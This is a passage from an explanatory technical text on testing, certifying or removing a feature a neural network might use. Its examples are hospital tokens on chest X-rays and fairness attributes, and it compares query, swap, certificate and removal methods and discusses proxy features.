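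Some tools also report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if those outputs satisfy it. SobolBox's developers describe these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound" in the competition report. An engineer who needs a proof should therefore check how the tool reached its verdict, or run a second tool that uses a different method. The competition's organisers want to eventually require tools to supply proofs that other software can check.

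An inconclusive result from a verifier isn't evidence that the network uses the tag. The bounds may have been too loose, as in the example where the two terms cancelled.

### Removing the feature

Stopping a network from receiving a feature is often easier than proving that the network does not use it. If software blacks out the same corner of every X-ray before the network receives it, no output can depend on what was in that corner. This holds for a network of any size or type. With a table of patient records, an engineer can delete the feature's column and train the model without it.

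All information about the token has to be removed. If the software covers each token with a black patch of the same shape, the network can still distinguish round tokens from square ones. If it adds a patch only where it detects a token, the patch still indicates that a token was there. Covering the same area in every image avoids both problems, but it may hide part of the patient.

A network trained on ordinary X-rays may respond oddly to a black corner, so the engineer should either retrain it or measure its accuracy again. Instead of blacking out the corner, the engineer could paste the same standard token over the original on every X-ray. The images then look normal, and the result can't depend on the original token. But if the network associates the standard token with a hospital that has many pneumonia cases, it will overestimate the risk for everyone. Averaging the outputs over several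 standard tokens may reduce this error, and the average still can't depend on the original token.

Zhang and Sun leave the sensitive attribute in the input but guarantee during training that it has no effect. They start with a network that is provably fair, for example because all its weights are zero. Each update then preserves fairness, using a technique called randomised response that hides the attribute's true value. The finished classifier makes the same decision whatever the attribute's value. Deleting the attribute would give the same guarantee without a special training method, although the resulting classifier might differ in accuracy.

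### Comparing the methods

The table gives the costs for the examples in this section.

| Method | What a clean result shows | Assumptions | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced queries | No change of $\varepsilon$ or more near one input | A valid limit on how fast the output can change | Ability to run the network | 59,049 runs for ten pixels, more than $10^{30}$ for 100 |
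| Random swaps | A change in at most 0.1% of cases, with 95% confidence | Independent trials, and future cases like the sampled ones | Ability to run the network | 3,000 swaps |
| Certificate for one input | No change above a stated size for any value in the range | Correct software, and rounding errors too small to matter | Weights | Often seconds or minutes, sometimes no verdict |
| Certificate for all inputs | The same, for every input in a stated set | The same | Weights | Feasible mainly for small networks |
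| Removal or fixed replacement | No direct use of the feature for any input | No trace of the feature left by the removal | Control of the input | Little computation, but often retraining |

Random swaps are a good first test because they take little compute, and one clear change in the output disproves the claim that the network ignores the tag. Aggregate SHAP over shuffled data uses the same kind of recombined inputs, but counting changes gives a bound that is easier to interpret. If 3,000 swaps change nothing, an engineer who needs a stronger guarantee for a particular patient can try to certify that patient's X-ray. For a large network, removing the tag is usually the only practical way to cover every future X-ray.

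Retraining cancels the results of every method except removal, because the others describe one set of weights.

### Stand-ins

Removing the token stops the network from using it directly, but the network can still use other signs of the hospital. Suppose again that each X-ray has a metal token and a printed label, either of which identifies the hospital. A network that uses the token predicts a 34% risk of pneumonia for every patient at one hospital and 1% for every patient at the other. The engineer removes the token and retrains the network, which learns to use the label and makes the same predictions. Swapping tokens no longer changes the predictions, so a certificate that the network doesn't use the token would be correct, but patients are no better off because their predicted risk still depends only on their hospital.

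Individual fairness has the same weakness, because it changes only the protected attribute. A hiring network that ignores gender but rejects applicants from mostly female occupations would pass. Zhang and Sun mention that such correlations make sensitive features hard to separate from other features, but their guarantee covers only the attribute itself.

The engineer can treat the token and the label as one feature and swap, certify or remove them together. This works for every stand-in on the engineer's list. Pipelines that propose candidate shortcuts, like Ravuru and Srivastava's, can add to the list, but no list is sure to be complete. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a typical NIH image are each enough to identify the hospital, so removing them all would leave little to diagnose.

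To find out whether the network uses the hospital in any form, the engineer could compare its predictions for patients without pneumonia at the two hospitals. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20% at one and 2% at the other. The network may have recognised the hospital, or the first hospital's patients may have other lung diseases that look like pneumonia. X-raying the same patients at both hospitals on the same day would distinguish these explanations, since the lungs would stay the same and everything that depends on the hospital would change. Editing the images wouldn't work, because nobody knows which pixels to change to make an X-ray look as if it came from the other hospital.
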